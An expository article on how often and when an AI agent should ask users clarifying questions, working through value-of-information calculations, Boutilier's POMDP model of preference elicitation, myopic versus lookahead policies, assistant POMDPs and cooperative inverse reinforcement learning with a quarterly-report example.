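# The cost of asking: when and how often an AI system should query people about their preferences during a task

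## What a question costs and what its answer is worth

An AI assistant rarely starts with a full account of what its user wants. Users leave things out of their instructions because they take them for granted or haven't thought about them yet. The assistant can guess, look for hints in the material it has, or ask. Preference elicitation means drawing out what people want so that a system can decide well for them, and research on it treats each question as an action with a downside. The subject grew out of the decision analysis of the 1960s. It has become a practical matter again because language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, can do a great deal of work between two messages from the user.

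*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case, in which an agent has to prepare a quarterly report. It spends 30 actions building the wrong table before it becomes clear that the person meant fiscal quarters, which follow the company's accounting year, and not calendar quarters. One question at the second step could have prevented the waste. The agent has to decide when to ask as well as whether to ask, because a question can also come too early. If the agent had opened a few folders first, it might have found last quarter's report and not needed to ask.

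A preference query is a question a system asks a person to learn what they want from the task. With language-model agents, it is usually called a clarifying question.

### The parts of the cost

The cost of a preference query, or elicitation cost, consists of the effort of answering, the interruption, the wait for the answer, and the risk that the answer is wrong. Most models combine these into one number. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) gives every question a cost that reflects the mental burden on the user, the computation behind an answer, the time it takes to process the question, and "many other factors". He holds this cost constant for simplicity, but acknowledges in a footnote that it would often be reasonable to let it vary with the person's preferences.

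Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, divide the cost of a question into parts. They imagine a procurement manager with several purchasing agents, each of which may lack a specification, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. Their model assigns one cost to sending the manager a question, for the interruption, and another to answering it, for the manager's time. It adds a cost for every period in which a purchase remains unfinished and for every search an agent makes through old records. Keeping these costs separate is useful because they don't always occur together. If the agent finds the specification in the records before the manager gets to the question, it withdraws the question, so the manager has been notified but spends no time answering. If the agent has other work to do in the meantime, such as collecting suppliers' prices, the wait may do almost no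 harm. And a question that takes five seconds to answer can still be very disruptive if it breaks someone's concentration, an effect that researchers in human-computer interaction have measured.

Not asking can also burden the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) combines three burdens in one cost function: reading questions, writing answers, and receiving the wrong action from the assistant. This is sensible because a person who gets the wrong report has to read it, notice the mistake and explain it, which uses up the same patience that a question would have.

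All of these models share a weakness. They have to put costs and benefits on one scale, and nobody really knows how many points of report quality a minute of a manager's attention is worth. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set the costs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, assign a fixed cost to each question and repeat their experiments with several values for it. Both approaches are reasonable, but any finding about how many questions an agent should ask depends on the assumed cost.

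### The value of an answer

On the other side of the scale is what the answer does for the decision. This takes a few definitions.

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number measuring how good it is for a particular person. Boutilier points out that these functions vary widely between users even when the rest of the decision stays the same, so a system can't learn them once and reuse them for everyone. A belief is a probability distribution over what the person might want. Expected utility is the average of the utilities, each weighted by its probability. After an answer, the system updates its belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each possibility by the chance of hearing that answer if the possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

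The value of information (VOI) of a question is the expected utility of deciding with the answer minus the expected utility of deciding without it. The idea goes back to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's work of 1961 and to Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" of 1966, which asked what a decision maker should be willing to pay to learn something before having to choose. In the notation of Dong and colleagues, with b for the belief, q for the question and y for a possible answer:

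VOI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) · V(b_y) − V(b)

V(b) is the expected utility of the best action under the present belief, and b_y is the belief after answer y. The system doesn't know which answer it will get, so it finds the best action for each possible answer and averages the expected utilities of those actions. It should therefore ask if the VOI exceeds the cost of the question, and otherwise act.

In the report example, suppose the agent puts the probability of calendar quarters at 0.7 and of fiscal quarters at 0.3, and that a right report is worth 10 and a wrong one 0. If the agent acts now, it should use calendar quarters and can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it could ask and was sure to get a true answer, it would get 10 either way. The answer is therefore worth 3, and the agent should ask only if asking costs less than that.

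But people misread questions and answer in haste. Suppose the answer is right 90% of the time, whichever kind of quarter the person wants. The agent hears "calendar" with probability 0.66 (0.63 from people who want calendar quarters and 0.03 from people who say so by mistake), and its belief in calendar quarters rises to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95. It hears "fiscal" with probability 0.34, and its belief in fiscal quarters rises to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. In both cases the agent should follow the answer, which is right 90% of the time, so the expected utility is 9 and the answer is worth 2.

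The same sums for other starting beliefs show how fast the value falls away as the agent grows surer of its guess:

| Belief (calendar / fiscal) | Acting now | Worth of a perfect answer | Worth of an answer right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The zeros arise because an answer has no value if it can't change the agent's decision, however much it changes the agent's belief. For example, if an agent is 95% sure that a person wants calendar quarters, and the person, who is right 90% of the time, says "fiscal", the agent should still think calendar quarters more likely. It would therefore build the same report whatever the person said.

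*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that keep a memory of their users' preferences, derives a matching rule from error rates. The agent should ask when the chance of a mistake without asking exceeds the cost of the question plus the error rate of the answer. In this example, those error rates are 0.3 without asking and 0.1 for the answer, so the cost must be below 0.2 of the difference between a right and a wrong report, which is again 2. The proof assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, and the paper states that the theorem is not evidence about how accurate people's answers are.

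Under this rule, the risk of a wrong answer can be either added to the cost of asking or subtracted from the value of the answer, but it should be counted only once. For example, if an answer would be worth 3 but its unreliability takes away 1, an agent can value the answer at 3 and add 1 to the cost, or value it at 2 and leave the cost alone. An agent that lowers the value to 2 and also adds 1 to the cost will ask too little.

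The value of an answer depends as much on the stakes as on the agent's doubt. If the right report were worth 100, the same 0.7/0.3 belief would make a perfect answer worth 30. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct guess at an animal earns 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earns 10. They say the decision to ask should depend on how ambiguous the request is, how bad a wrong action would be, and how much effort the question requires from the user. A rule based only on the agent's confidence accounts for the first factor but not the other two.

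A related mistake is to choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove, a quantity known as information gain. Suppose the agent also doesn't know whether the person will read the report on Tuesday or Wednesday, and thinks the two equally likely. Asking about the day would remove one bit of uncertainty, compared with about 0.88 bits for the question about quarters. An agent that chose by information gain would therefore ask about the day, even though the answer changes nothing in the report. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to information gain in general because it doesn't measure how well the task goes afterwards.

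They also stress that people can correct a mistake after the fact, which much earlier work on clarification left out. Suppose the person spots the error in a wrong report and the agent redoes the table at a total cost of 2, so that the wrong report is worth 8 instead of 0. Acting at once now yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, and even a perfect answer is worth only 0.6. Many questions cost more than that. So an assistant whose work is quick to check and easy to redo should often go ahead without asking. This seems to me the most neglected point in the everyday complaint that AI systems don't ask enough.

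Papers use the term VOI in different ways, which can mislead anyone who compares them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use it to mean the expected reward after the answer, without subtracting the reward of acting now. They compare the two rewards in a later step, so the decision is the same, but their VOI figures are not comparable with those of Dong and colleagues. Decision analysts also often state VOI as a buying price, the most a person would pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* works through examples with exponential utility, a standard model of constant risk aversion. The buying price and the gain in expected utility rank pieces of information in the same order within one decision, but the rankings can differ across separate decisions. This matters when an assistant has several tasks open and time for only one question.

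### Preferences, facts and permission

The calculations above assume that only the person can settle the question, which often isn't true. An agent preparing a report might ask three kinds of question. "Do you want fiscal or calendar quarters?" concerns a preference. "When does the company's fiscal year begin?" concerns a fact that the agent can find in the accounts. "May I send the report to the board?" is a request for permission, since the agent already has a next step in mind and needs someone's consent to it.

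Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes preferences from facts in its account of trustworthy agents. An agent can research some missing facts itself, but only the user can settle questions of preference or intent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and look up a fact or defer when it is unsure of the fact.

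An agent can't directly tell why it is uncertain. Statisticians split a model's uncertainty into a part that comes from missing knowledge and a part that would remain even with that knowledge, such as when a request has two readings. The standard way to calculate the split averages over many versions of a model that are compatible with its training data. A deployed language model is a single version, so the calculation returns zero for the first part and assigns all the uncertainty to the second, even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. An agent that relied on this result would ask its user about things it should have looked up.

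Preferences, like facts, may already be in records that an AI system can search, so the person is not always the only source of them. Wang and colleagues mention travel preferences in someone's emails or calendar, and preferences about how a program should behave that are already in its tests.

A request for permission can be right even when the agent is nearly certain of a yes, because its purpose is to leave control with the person. People who waive such requests won't necessarily mind clarifying questions. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the programming agent Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Users who do this no longer check each step, so they may well want a clarifying question more than before.

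Studies of agents often count questions about preferences together with other questions. In Anthropic's data, the most common reasons for Claude Code to stop were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information (21%) and to clarify a vague request (13%). Diagnostic information is factual, but a choice between approaches could be a matter of taste or a technical problem that the agent has handed back. Preference queries might therefore make up 13% of these stops or nearly half of them, not counting the less common reasons. Gulati and colleagues sort missing information into goals, constraints, inputs and context. An unclear goal usually means the agent doesn't know what the person wants, but an unnamed data source or a missing piece of domain knowledge may be a matter of fact. A query rate (the number of questions per step or per task) is hard to interpret without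 knowing which kinds of question it includes.

### Questions inside a longer task

The worked example had one question and one decision, but a real task has many steps, and at each one the agent can ask a question or do something else. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a situation by its possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the present state includes everything from the past that helps predict what comes next. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. For the report, the state would include which tables exist and whether the report has gone out.

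An MDP assumes that the agent can see the whole state. The report agent can't, because its reward depends partly on a person's preferences, which it can't observe directly. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this limitation by giving the agent observations that depend on the hidden part of the state without fully revealing it. An answer from the person is one such observation, and last quarter's report in a folder is another.

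Because the state is hidden, the agent works with a belief state, which is its probability distribution over the possible states. In the example, the belief state starts at 0.7 for calendar quarters and rises to about 0.95 after the answer "calendar". It summarizes everything useful in the history of observations, so a policy for a POMDP can choose actions using the belief state alone. An agent might ask a question at 0.7 but would start on the table at 0.95.

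The model suits this subject because it needs no special rule for questions. Asking is an action that changes the belief state but none of the tables. Its reward is negative because it burdens the person, so it belongs in a policy only if the better actions that follow make up for that penalty. Timing needs no special rule either. The agent can import the monthly sales figures first, since both versions of the report need them, and ask just before the work that depends on the answer, or it can ask at once and import the figures while it waits.

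## Preference elicitation as a POMDP

In a POMDP, the value of a question depends on everything that may follow it, including further questions. The system that came just before the POMDP approach used a myopic policy. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) valued each question as if it were the last one before the decision. Boutilier started from their work and built an example in which such a policy does badly.

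### Asking one question at a time

Chajewska and colleagues worked on prenatal testing. Two tests can detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome early in a pregnancy, and both raise the risk of a miscarriage. Which test a woman should have, if any, depends on how she weighs these outcomes, yet the usual practice was to recommend testing to every woman over 35. The alternative was to ask each patient about her preferences, but the decision model had 108 possible outcomes, and an interview covering all of them would be longer than any patient would accept.

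Their questions follow a pattern called the standard gamble. The system fixes the best outcome at a utility of 1 and the worst at 0. It offers the person a choice between a third outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst with probability 1 − l. The gamble has an expected utility of l, so a person who prefers the certain outcome values it at l or more. In the report example, suppose the best outcome is a report in fiscal quarters and the worst is no report. The agent could ask whether the person would rather have a calendar-quarter report for certain, or an 80% chance of the fiscal-quarter report and a 20% chance of no report. Someone who chooses the calendar-quarter report gives it a utility of at least 0.8.

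Interviewers traditionally repeat this question with different probabilities until the person's preference flips. That takes a long time for each outcome, and people's answers are least reliable close to the flip. Chajewska and colleagues instead let the system switch between outcomes from one question to the next. It starts from a probability distribution over utility functions, learned from earlier patients, and finds the strategy that is best on average. It then estimates the expected loss, which is how much worse that strategy is, on average, than the one each possible patient would want. If the loss is below a set threshold, the system stops. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest VOI, updates its belief and repeats the process. There are infinitely many possible values of l, but Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best one always lies at a point where two strategies tie,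 so the system only has to check a short list.

They tested the system on the recorded utility functions of 51 pregnant women, learning from four fifths of the records and testing on the rest. With a looser threshold, it asked between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, and lost between 0.01 and 0.04 in utility. A tighter threshold raised the average to between 5.9 and 9.0 questions and cut the loss to 0.015 or less. The questions were fairly easy, since l was on average 0.21 away from the point where the woman's preference would have flipped. These are good results for so few questions, but the sample is small, and testing on recorded utility functions leaves out the fatigue and confusion that people can experience when answering questions.

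### When no single answer changes the decision

Chajewska and colleagues acknowledge that their VOI is myopic, and call the full calculation, over all combinations of later questions, intractable. Boutilier shows how a myopic VOI can fail, using an example with seven outcomes and seven decisions. If the first six outcomes are arranged in a ring, the person likes two neighbouring ones and dislikes the other four. The system considers the six possible pairs equally likely. A liked outcome has a utility between 0.9 and 1, and a disliked one between 0 and 0.1. Each of the first six decisions leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, so whichever pair the person likes, exactly one of these decisions guarantees a liked outcome. The seventh decision always leads to the seventh outcome, whose utility is between 0.7 and 0.8.

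The midpoints of these ranges (0.95, 0.05 and 0.75) are enough to work out what the system should do. Before any question, each outcome in the ring has a one-in-three chance of being liked, so its expected utility is 0.95/3 + 0.05 × 2/3 = 0.35. Every risky decision therefore has an expected utility of 0.35, compared with 0.75 for the safe one.

Suppose the system asks whether the person likes the second outcome, and the answer is reliable. If the answer is yes, two pairs remain: the first and second outcomes, or the second and third. The second outcome is now worth 0.95, and each of its neighbours, which has an even chance of being liked, is worth 0.5. A decision that leads to the second outcome or one of its neighbours is worth the average, 0.725, which is still less than 0.75. If the answer is no, four pairs remain and the best risky decision is worth only 0.5.

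| What the system knows | Pairs left | Best risky decision | Safe decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| One outcome is disliked | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| One outcome is liked | 2 | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| The pair | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The system takes the safe decision whatever the first answer is, so the VOI of the first question is zero. By symmetry, this holds whichever of the six outcomes in the ring the question is about. Sharper questions don't help either. If the system asked whether the second outcome was worth more than 0.95, a yes would raise the value of the best risky decision to 0.7375, and no threshold would raise it above 0.75. A policy that compares the VOI of one question with its cost therefore never asks a question.

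Yet a short series of questions finds the pair. If the first answer is yes, two pairs remain and a second question identifies the right one. If the first answer is no, a second question can split the four remaining pairs in half, and a third identifies the right one. The system needs two questions a third of the time and three otherwise, an average of about 2.67. It then takes the matching decision, worth 0.95. At a cost of 0.02 per question, the net value is 0.95 − 0.053, or about 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the policy that doesn't ask. Asking is worthwhile at any cost below 0.075 per question. Boutilier's two sample conversations fit this pattern, with one reaching a decision after two questions and the other after three.

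Boutilier's own run assumed that 3% of answers were wrong. At that rate, a series of two or three questions gets at least one wrong answer about 8% of the time. Even if every such error led to a decision worth only 0.05, the net value would be at least 0.82.

The example is less damaging to Chajewska and colleagues than it looks, because their system stops when the expected loss is small, instead of comparing VOI with cost. Here the expected loss of the safe decision is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. With any threshold below that, their system would keep asking, but it would have no basis for choosing its first question, since every question has a VOI of zero. Once it happened to ask a useful question, it could use VOI to choose the next one. After a yes, the next question is worth 0.20. After a no, a question about an outcome that belongs to only one of the four remaining pairs is worth 0.05. Continuing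 this way takes 17/6 questions on average (about 2.83), hardly more than the best plan, so nearly all the harm in this example comes from not asking a first question.

The kind of question also matters. Boutilier's system can only ask about single outcomes. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014), in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, considered a system that can ask one question of any kind with a given number of possible answers. They proved that no such question has a higher VOI than the best question of the form "which of these decisions do you prefer?" In the ring example, the system could ask whether the person prefers the first decision to the safe one. The answer is yes one time in six, and a yes leads to a gain of 0.20, so the question is worth 0.033. That exceeds the cost of 0.02, so the myopic policy starts asking. It goes through the risky decisions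 one by one and needs 3.33 questions on average.

| Policy | Average number of questions | Net value at 0.02 per question |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, questions about outcomes | 0 | 0.75 |
| Myopic after a useful first question | 2.83 | 0.89 |
| Myopic, questions about decisions | 3.33 | 0.88 |
| Best sequence | 2.67 | 0.90 |

So a myopic system that can ask about whole decisions loses very little here. It would fail again if a question cost more than 0.033, and Cohn and colleagues show that questions about single decisions are not enough for longer sequences. The system may then need to ask which of several groups contains the best decision. In the ring, it would ask whether the best choice is among the first three risky decisions or the last three. That question has a VOI of zero on its own but is a good first question.

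### How far ahead to look

One obvious remedy is to look two questions ahead instead of one. In the ring example, the best plan with at most two questions gains 0.10 over the safe decision, so a system with this horizon starts asking if a question costs less than 0.05, which includes Boutilier's cost of 0.02. If a question costs between 0.05 and 0.075, however, the two-step system still does not start asking, even though the full series is worthwhile.

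Other problems need a longer horizon. *Depth or Description?* (2026) considers a system that has to guess a hidden label and may decline to guess. If no set of fewer than k answers changes its belief about the label, then looking fewer than k questions ahead has exactly the same value as stopping. For example, suppose the label is whether the sum of three hidden bits is odd or even, and each question gives a noisy reading of one bit. Two readings reveal nothing about the label, however reliable they are, so lookahead is useful only if it covers at least three questions. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (2018) cites a result of Garnett and colleagues that one-step lookahead can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy that looks two or more steps ahead.

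Information gain was a poor measure of a question's worth in the quarterly report example, but it works better here. The first question in the ring example changes no decision, but it removes 0.92 bits of uncertainty about which pair the person likes, so a system that chose questions by information gain would ask it. *Depth or Description?* proves a more general result. Suppose a hidden cause determines the label, and the answers are independent once the cause is known. Then, whenever any series of questions is worth asking, at least one question on its own changes the belief about the cause.

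The result depends on how the designer describes the cause. If the system measures uncertainty about the whole utility function, asking whether the safe outcome is worth more than 0.75 removes a full bit, which is more than the 0.92 bits but doesn't help find the pair. *Depth or Description?* gives a similar example with two bits, an irrelevant question with four possible answers, and a budget of two questions. A rule based on information achieves the maximum possible gain when the cause consists of only the two bits, but no gain when it also includes the irrelevant item. Two-step lookahead on the actual payoff succeeds under both descriptions.

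These examples are all constructed, and it is harder to know how often the problem arises in ordinary conversations. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) simulated games of Twenty Questions about animals with OpenAI's GPT-5. It compared the question that gained the most information immediately with the one that gained the most over the next two to five questions. The two sometimes differed, but less often later in the game, which suggests that looking ahead matters most at the start. But the simulation measured information gained rather than decision quality, and its estimates came from limited random samples, so it doesn't establish that looking ahead produces a better policy.

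### Boutilier's model

Boutilier avoids the choice of a horizon by treating the whole conversation as one POMDP. Its parts are as follows.

- The hidden state is the person's utility function u, written as n numbers between 0 and 1, one for each outcome. It never changes during the conversation.
- The actions are queries and decisions. A query leaves the state as it was. A decision ends the process and earns its expected utility under u.
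- The observations are answers, which may be wrong. For each type of query, the model has a fixed probability of a false yes and a fixed probability of a false no.
- The belief state is a probability density P over all possible utility functions.

The standard-gamble query q_i(l) asks whether outcome i has a utility of at least l. If a wrong yes and a wrong no each have a probability of 3%, then after a yes the system applies Bayes' rule with a weight of 0.97 for utility functions that give outcome i a utility of at least l, and 0.03 for all others.

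The expected utility of a decision d under the belief P, written EU(d, P), depends only on the average utility of each outcome. The spread around the average has no effect on what a decision is worth now, though it determines what there is to learn from a question. The best policy follows from three equations, known as Bellman equations, which define the value of a belief in terms of the beliefs that may come after it:

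V\*(P) = max over all actions a of Q\*_a(P)

Q\*_d(P) = EU(d, P) for a decision d

Q\*_i(l, P) = −c + γ Σ P(r | q_i(l), P) · V\*(P_r) for a query q_i(l)

V\*(P) is the highest expected value the system can achieve from belief P, and each Q\* is the value of taking one action first and acting optimally afterwards. The sum is over the possible answers r, and P_r is the belief after answer r. The cost c is a positive number here, so the equation subtracts it. Boutilier writes "+ c", which is correct only if c is a negative reward.

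The myopic policy differs from this one in a single term. It replaces V\*(P_r) in the third equation with the value of the best decision the system could take immediately after the answer. In the ring example, this changes the value after a first yes from 0.93 (0.95 minus the cost of one more question) to 0.75.

The equations also include a stopping rule, so the system needs no separate limit on the number of questions. It stops asking as soon as some decision has a higher Q\* than every query. Because V\* is defined for every possible belief, the same policy works however much the system knows about a person at the start.

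The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of everything that comes after a question. It is the only part of the model that penalizes delay itself, and it can reduce the value of asking by more than the stated cost of a question does. In one of Boutilier's experiments, γ is 0.95 and a question costs 0.01. If the final decision is worth 0.5, discounting takes away another 0.025 per question, more than twice the stated cost. The ring example left out discounting. With γ at 0.95, its net value of asking would fall from 0.90 to about 0.78, barely above the value of the safe decision.

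### Computing a policy

POMDPs are hard to solve even when the states and actions are finite. Here both are continuous, because a utility and the threshold in a question can each be any number between 0 and 1. Boutilier therefore approximates both the beliefs and the values.

He represents a belief as a mixture of uniform distributions, each of which gives a lower and an upper bound for the utility of every outcome. An answer cuts each component in two. For example, suppose the system's belief about a utility is uniform between 0.4 and 0.7, and the user answers that it is at least 0.5. With 3% noise, the part from 0.5 to 0.7 gets a weight of 98.5% and the part from 0.4 to 0.5 gets 1.5%. The number of components can double with every answer, so ten answers could turn one component into 1,024. The program drops components with little weight.

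He estimates the values with one quadratic function for each type of query, which takes the bounds of a single component and the threshold l and returns an estimate of Q\*. The program fits these functions by picking beliefs and queries at random, computing the right-hand side of the Bellman equation from its current estimates (a step called a backup), and adjusting the functions to match. All this happens offline, before any conversation with a user. During the conversation, the system only has to evaluate the fitted functions and pick the best action, which took a few hundredths of a second.

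The first test had four outcomes, six decisions and a cost of 0.08 per question. The initial round of backups took 83 seconds, and 160,000 more took about 3.3 hours on a desktop computer of the time. The average Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, was around 2.5%. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each backup took 0.57 seconds, so that run's 240,000 backups come to about 38 hours.

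The resulting policies usually asked few questions, but Boutilier says that they often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones. In the ring example, some runs kept asking about an outcome after the system already knew enough to make the best decision. He blames the crude quadratic functions, and the Bellman error in that example supports his explanation. It stayed near 0.025, while a question cost 0.02, and an error that large can easily hide the difference between a useful question and a wasted one.

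A second cause is probably the way he extends the values from single components to mixtures. He argues that the value of a query under a mixture equals the weighted average of its values under the components. This is correct for decisions, but for queries the average is only an upper bound, because it treats the system as if it would learn which component was true as soon as it asked any query.

The ring example shows the effect. If the system knew the pair, it should decide at once and get 0.95, because asking another question first would leave only 0.93. Averaging over the six pairs therefore gives every query a value of 0.93, even one whose answer the system already knows. The true values are about 0.90 for a good first question and 0.88 for a pointless one, but under the averaging rule they look equally good, and both look better than the safe decision. Boutilier restricts the program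 to questions for which both answers are reasonably probable, which removes the most pointless ones. A small Bellman error does not rule out this problem, because the backups use the same rule.

So the equations and the ring example support looking ahead more than the experiments do. The paper doesn't report how many questions the approximate policy saves compared with a greedy one. It leaves that comparison to a longer version.

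Most later work went back to myopic selection. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) describes the ideal policy as a sequential decision process, calls it "very difficult to compute", and chooses one question at a time. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) does the same. Cohn and colleagues add that myopic selection has strong guarantees in some settings, and that evaluating even a single question can require a lot of computation.

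Boutilier returned to the problem with a different method. In *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, Martin, Boutilier and colleagues (2024) still describe most approaches as myopic, but they consider it too complex to plan for every possible conversation in advance, as the 2002 POMDP tried to do. Their recommender system instead searches ahead during the conversation, from the point it has reached. It learns from past sessions to predict people's answers and the value of the final recommendation, which avoids the difficult step of updating beliefs. They report clearly better recommendations than standard baselines on several tasks.

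### One decision at the end

Boutilier's model includes questions and one final decision, but no work in between. It could treat a search through old folders as a low-effort query with an unreliable answer, but it couldn't represent building a table, which changes something other than the system's belief and doesn't end the process. An agent that followed this model would ask all its questions first and then deliver the quarterly report in a single step.

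The model can therefore determine how many questions to ask and in what order, since each answer affects which question is worth asking next, but not when to ask them during the work. Cohn and colleagues also assume that the system makes one decision after the last question, and they leave the harder case, in which it mixes questions with other actions, to future research. Neither model can represent the 30 actions that the report agent wasted on the wrong table, because the system in each model does nothing that it might have to redo.

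## Asking at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of a task

An agent can choose when to ask only if its model includes working on the task as well as asking questions. For the quarterly report, the model has to include the person's preference, which the agent can't see, and the state of the work, which it can see. The agent can then ask a question before any step, after the last one, or never.

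### The assistant POMDP

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2006) presents a model of this kind for a computer assistant that watches someone work and can step in to help. The person picks a goal at the start, such as a dish to cook, and doesn't tell the assistant what it is. The assistant then takes any number of actions before passing the turn to the person, and they continue to alternate. This assistant POMDP has the following parts.

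- The state is a pair (w, g). The world state w covers everything the assistant can see, such as which tables exist, and g is the person's goal. Nothing the assistant does changes g.
- The actions are the things the assistant can do, including passing.
- The transitions give the probability that an action changes one world state into another. After a pass, the change depends on the person, who takes action a with probability π(a | w, g).
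- The observations are the world state and the person's latest action.
- The reward is negative. Every action by the assistant or the person has a cost, and the assistant tries to minimize the expected total.

Passing isn't free in this model, because the person then has to do the next step, and the person's effort counts towards the total.

The assistant updates its belief about the goal whenever the person acts:

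P(g | history, a) ∝ P(g | history) · π(a | w, g)

This is Bayes' rule, with ∝ standing for the final rescaling. For example, suppose the report agent starts with a probability of 0.3 that the person wants fiscal quarters, then sees them open a folder of fiscal-year accounts. If 60% of people who want fiscal quarters would open that folder, and 10% of other people would, the probability rises to 0.18/0.25, or 0.72, without the agent asking anything.

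Fern and colleagues argued that in many settings an assistant gains little from actions whose only purpose is to gather information, because a person pursuing a goal tends to reveal it quickly. They tested their assistant with 12 people in two game-like environments and found that it significantly reduced the people's effort. The assistant couldn't ask questions in these tests, though the paper mentions them as a possible extension.

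A question can be added to the model as an action with cost c that leaves the tables unchanged. The reply is an action the person takes with a probability that depends on the goal, so the update rule above applies to it as it does to the opened folder. In a longer paper with the same title, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) allow transitions to depend on the goal, partly so that the model can represent communication.

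If b is the belief about the goal, the lowest expected cost from any point in the task is

V(w, b) = min over all actions a of [cost of a + expected value of V(w′, b′)]

where w′ and b′ are the world state and the belief after the action. Boutilier's equations tracked only the belief. Here, building a table changes w, asking a question changes b, and watching the person work can change both. The best policy asks at the points where the answer is expected to save more than c over the rest of the task, compared with the best alternative action. One such alternative is to do some work and ask later, which is how the model decides on timing.

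Fern and colleagues considered the exact solution intractable for all but the simplest settings, so they scored each action as if the assistant knew the goal and averaged the scores over the possible goals. This shortcut wrongly assumes that the assistant will know the goal after one more step, whatever it does. Boutilier's averaging rule has the same flaw. An assistant that follows the shortcut has no reason to ask a question when passing scores better, and it often passes when it is unsure. That works well if the assistant can watch a person work. It would be a poor rule for an agent that works alone overnight, because passing would teach it nothing. Fern and colleagues suggest adding a short search over the assistant's future beliefs in settings where questions are useful.

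They also assume that the assistant sees the whole world, so it can learn about the goal only from the person. Modeling an agent that might find last quarter's report in an unopened folder requires treating part of the world as hidden, as well as the goal. Fern and colleagues describe this extension as relatively straightforward.

The assumption that the goal stays fixed is more doubtful. In informal trials, people changed their goals partway through, so each participant in the main study was assigned a goal. In ordinary use, an answer from the start of a long task can go out of date before the agent acts on it. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the preference change between rounds of repeated work, so an assistant can't rely on an earlier answer.

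### When the person is a second player

The person in an assistant POMDP pursues a goal without considering what the assistant might learn from their actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) makes the person a second player, in the basic form of what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which depends on the world state s, the human's action a^H, the robot's action a^R, and the human's preferences θ. Only the human observes θ, but both players know the prior probability of each possible value.

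Because the human and the robot share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, so the designer doesn't have to add teaching or learning as a separate objective. A question is one of the robot's actions, and its cost reduces the reward for both. The human can also volunteer information at any time, and has good reason to when they notice that the robot is about to make a mistake.

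This game can still be written as a POMDP. In the version in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the hidden state consists of the world state and the human's preferences, and the observation is the human's last action. Each action in the POMDP combines a robot move with a decision rule that assigns a human action to every possible θ. For the report, one such rule would be "object if you want fiscal quarters, and otherwise say nothing".

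Under that rule, silence is evidence of what the person wants. Suppose the agent announces that it will use calendar quarters, and a person who wants fiscal quarters would object 80% of the time. If nobody objects, the agent's probability that the person wants calendar quarters rises from 0.7 to 0.7/0.76, or about 0.92. If a right report is worth 10 and a wrong one 0, a perfect answer is now worth about 0.8, down from 3 before the announcement. Since a question costs 1, the agent should go ahead without asking.

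But if the person never saw the announcement, the belief should have stayed at 0.7 and the agent should have asked. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studied a related problem, in which a robot tries whichever of several options a person chooses. Treating the choices purely as a code can let the robot learn as well as possible, but it can also perform arbitrarily badly if the robot reads the code differently from how the person uses it. This is a good argument for explicit questions. They take more effort than silence, but a reply shows that the person has at least seen the question.

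### Learning and acting in one policy

A common alternative is to first find out what the person wants and then act on it. Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, call this reward learning. One module interacts with the person and produces a probability distribution over reward functions. Another module then acts to maximize the expected reward under that distribution, without asking further questions. In assistance, a single policy does both jobs, and it learns about the person's preferences only because that helps it act better later.

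In TalkRL's *Rohin Shah* (2022), a podcast interview, Shah describes a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and any guess would probably be wrong. But the crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, ask Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. A system that separates learning from acting can't form this plan, because the plan relies on an answer the robot doesn't have yet.

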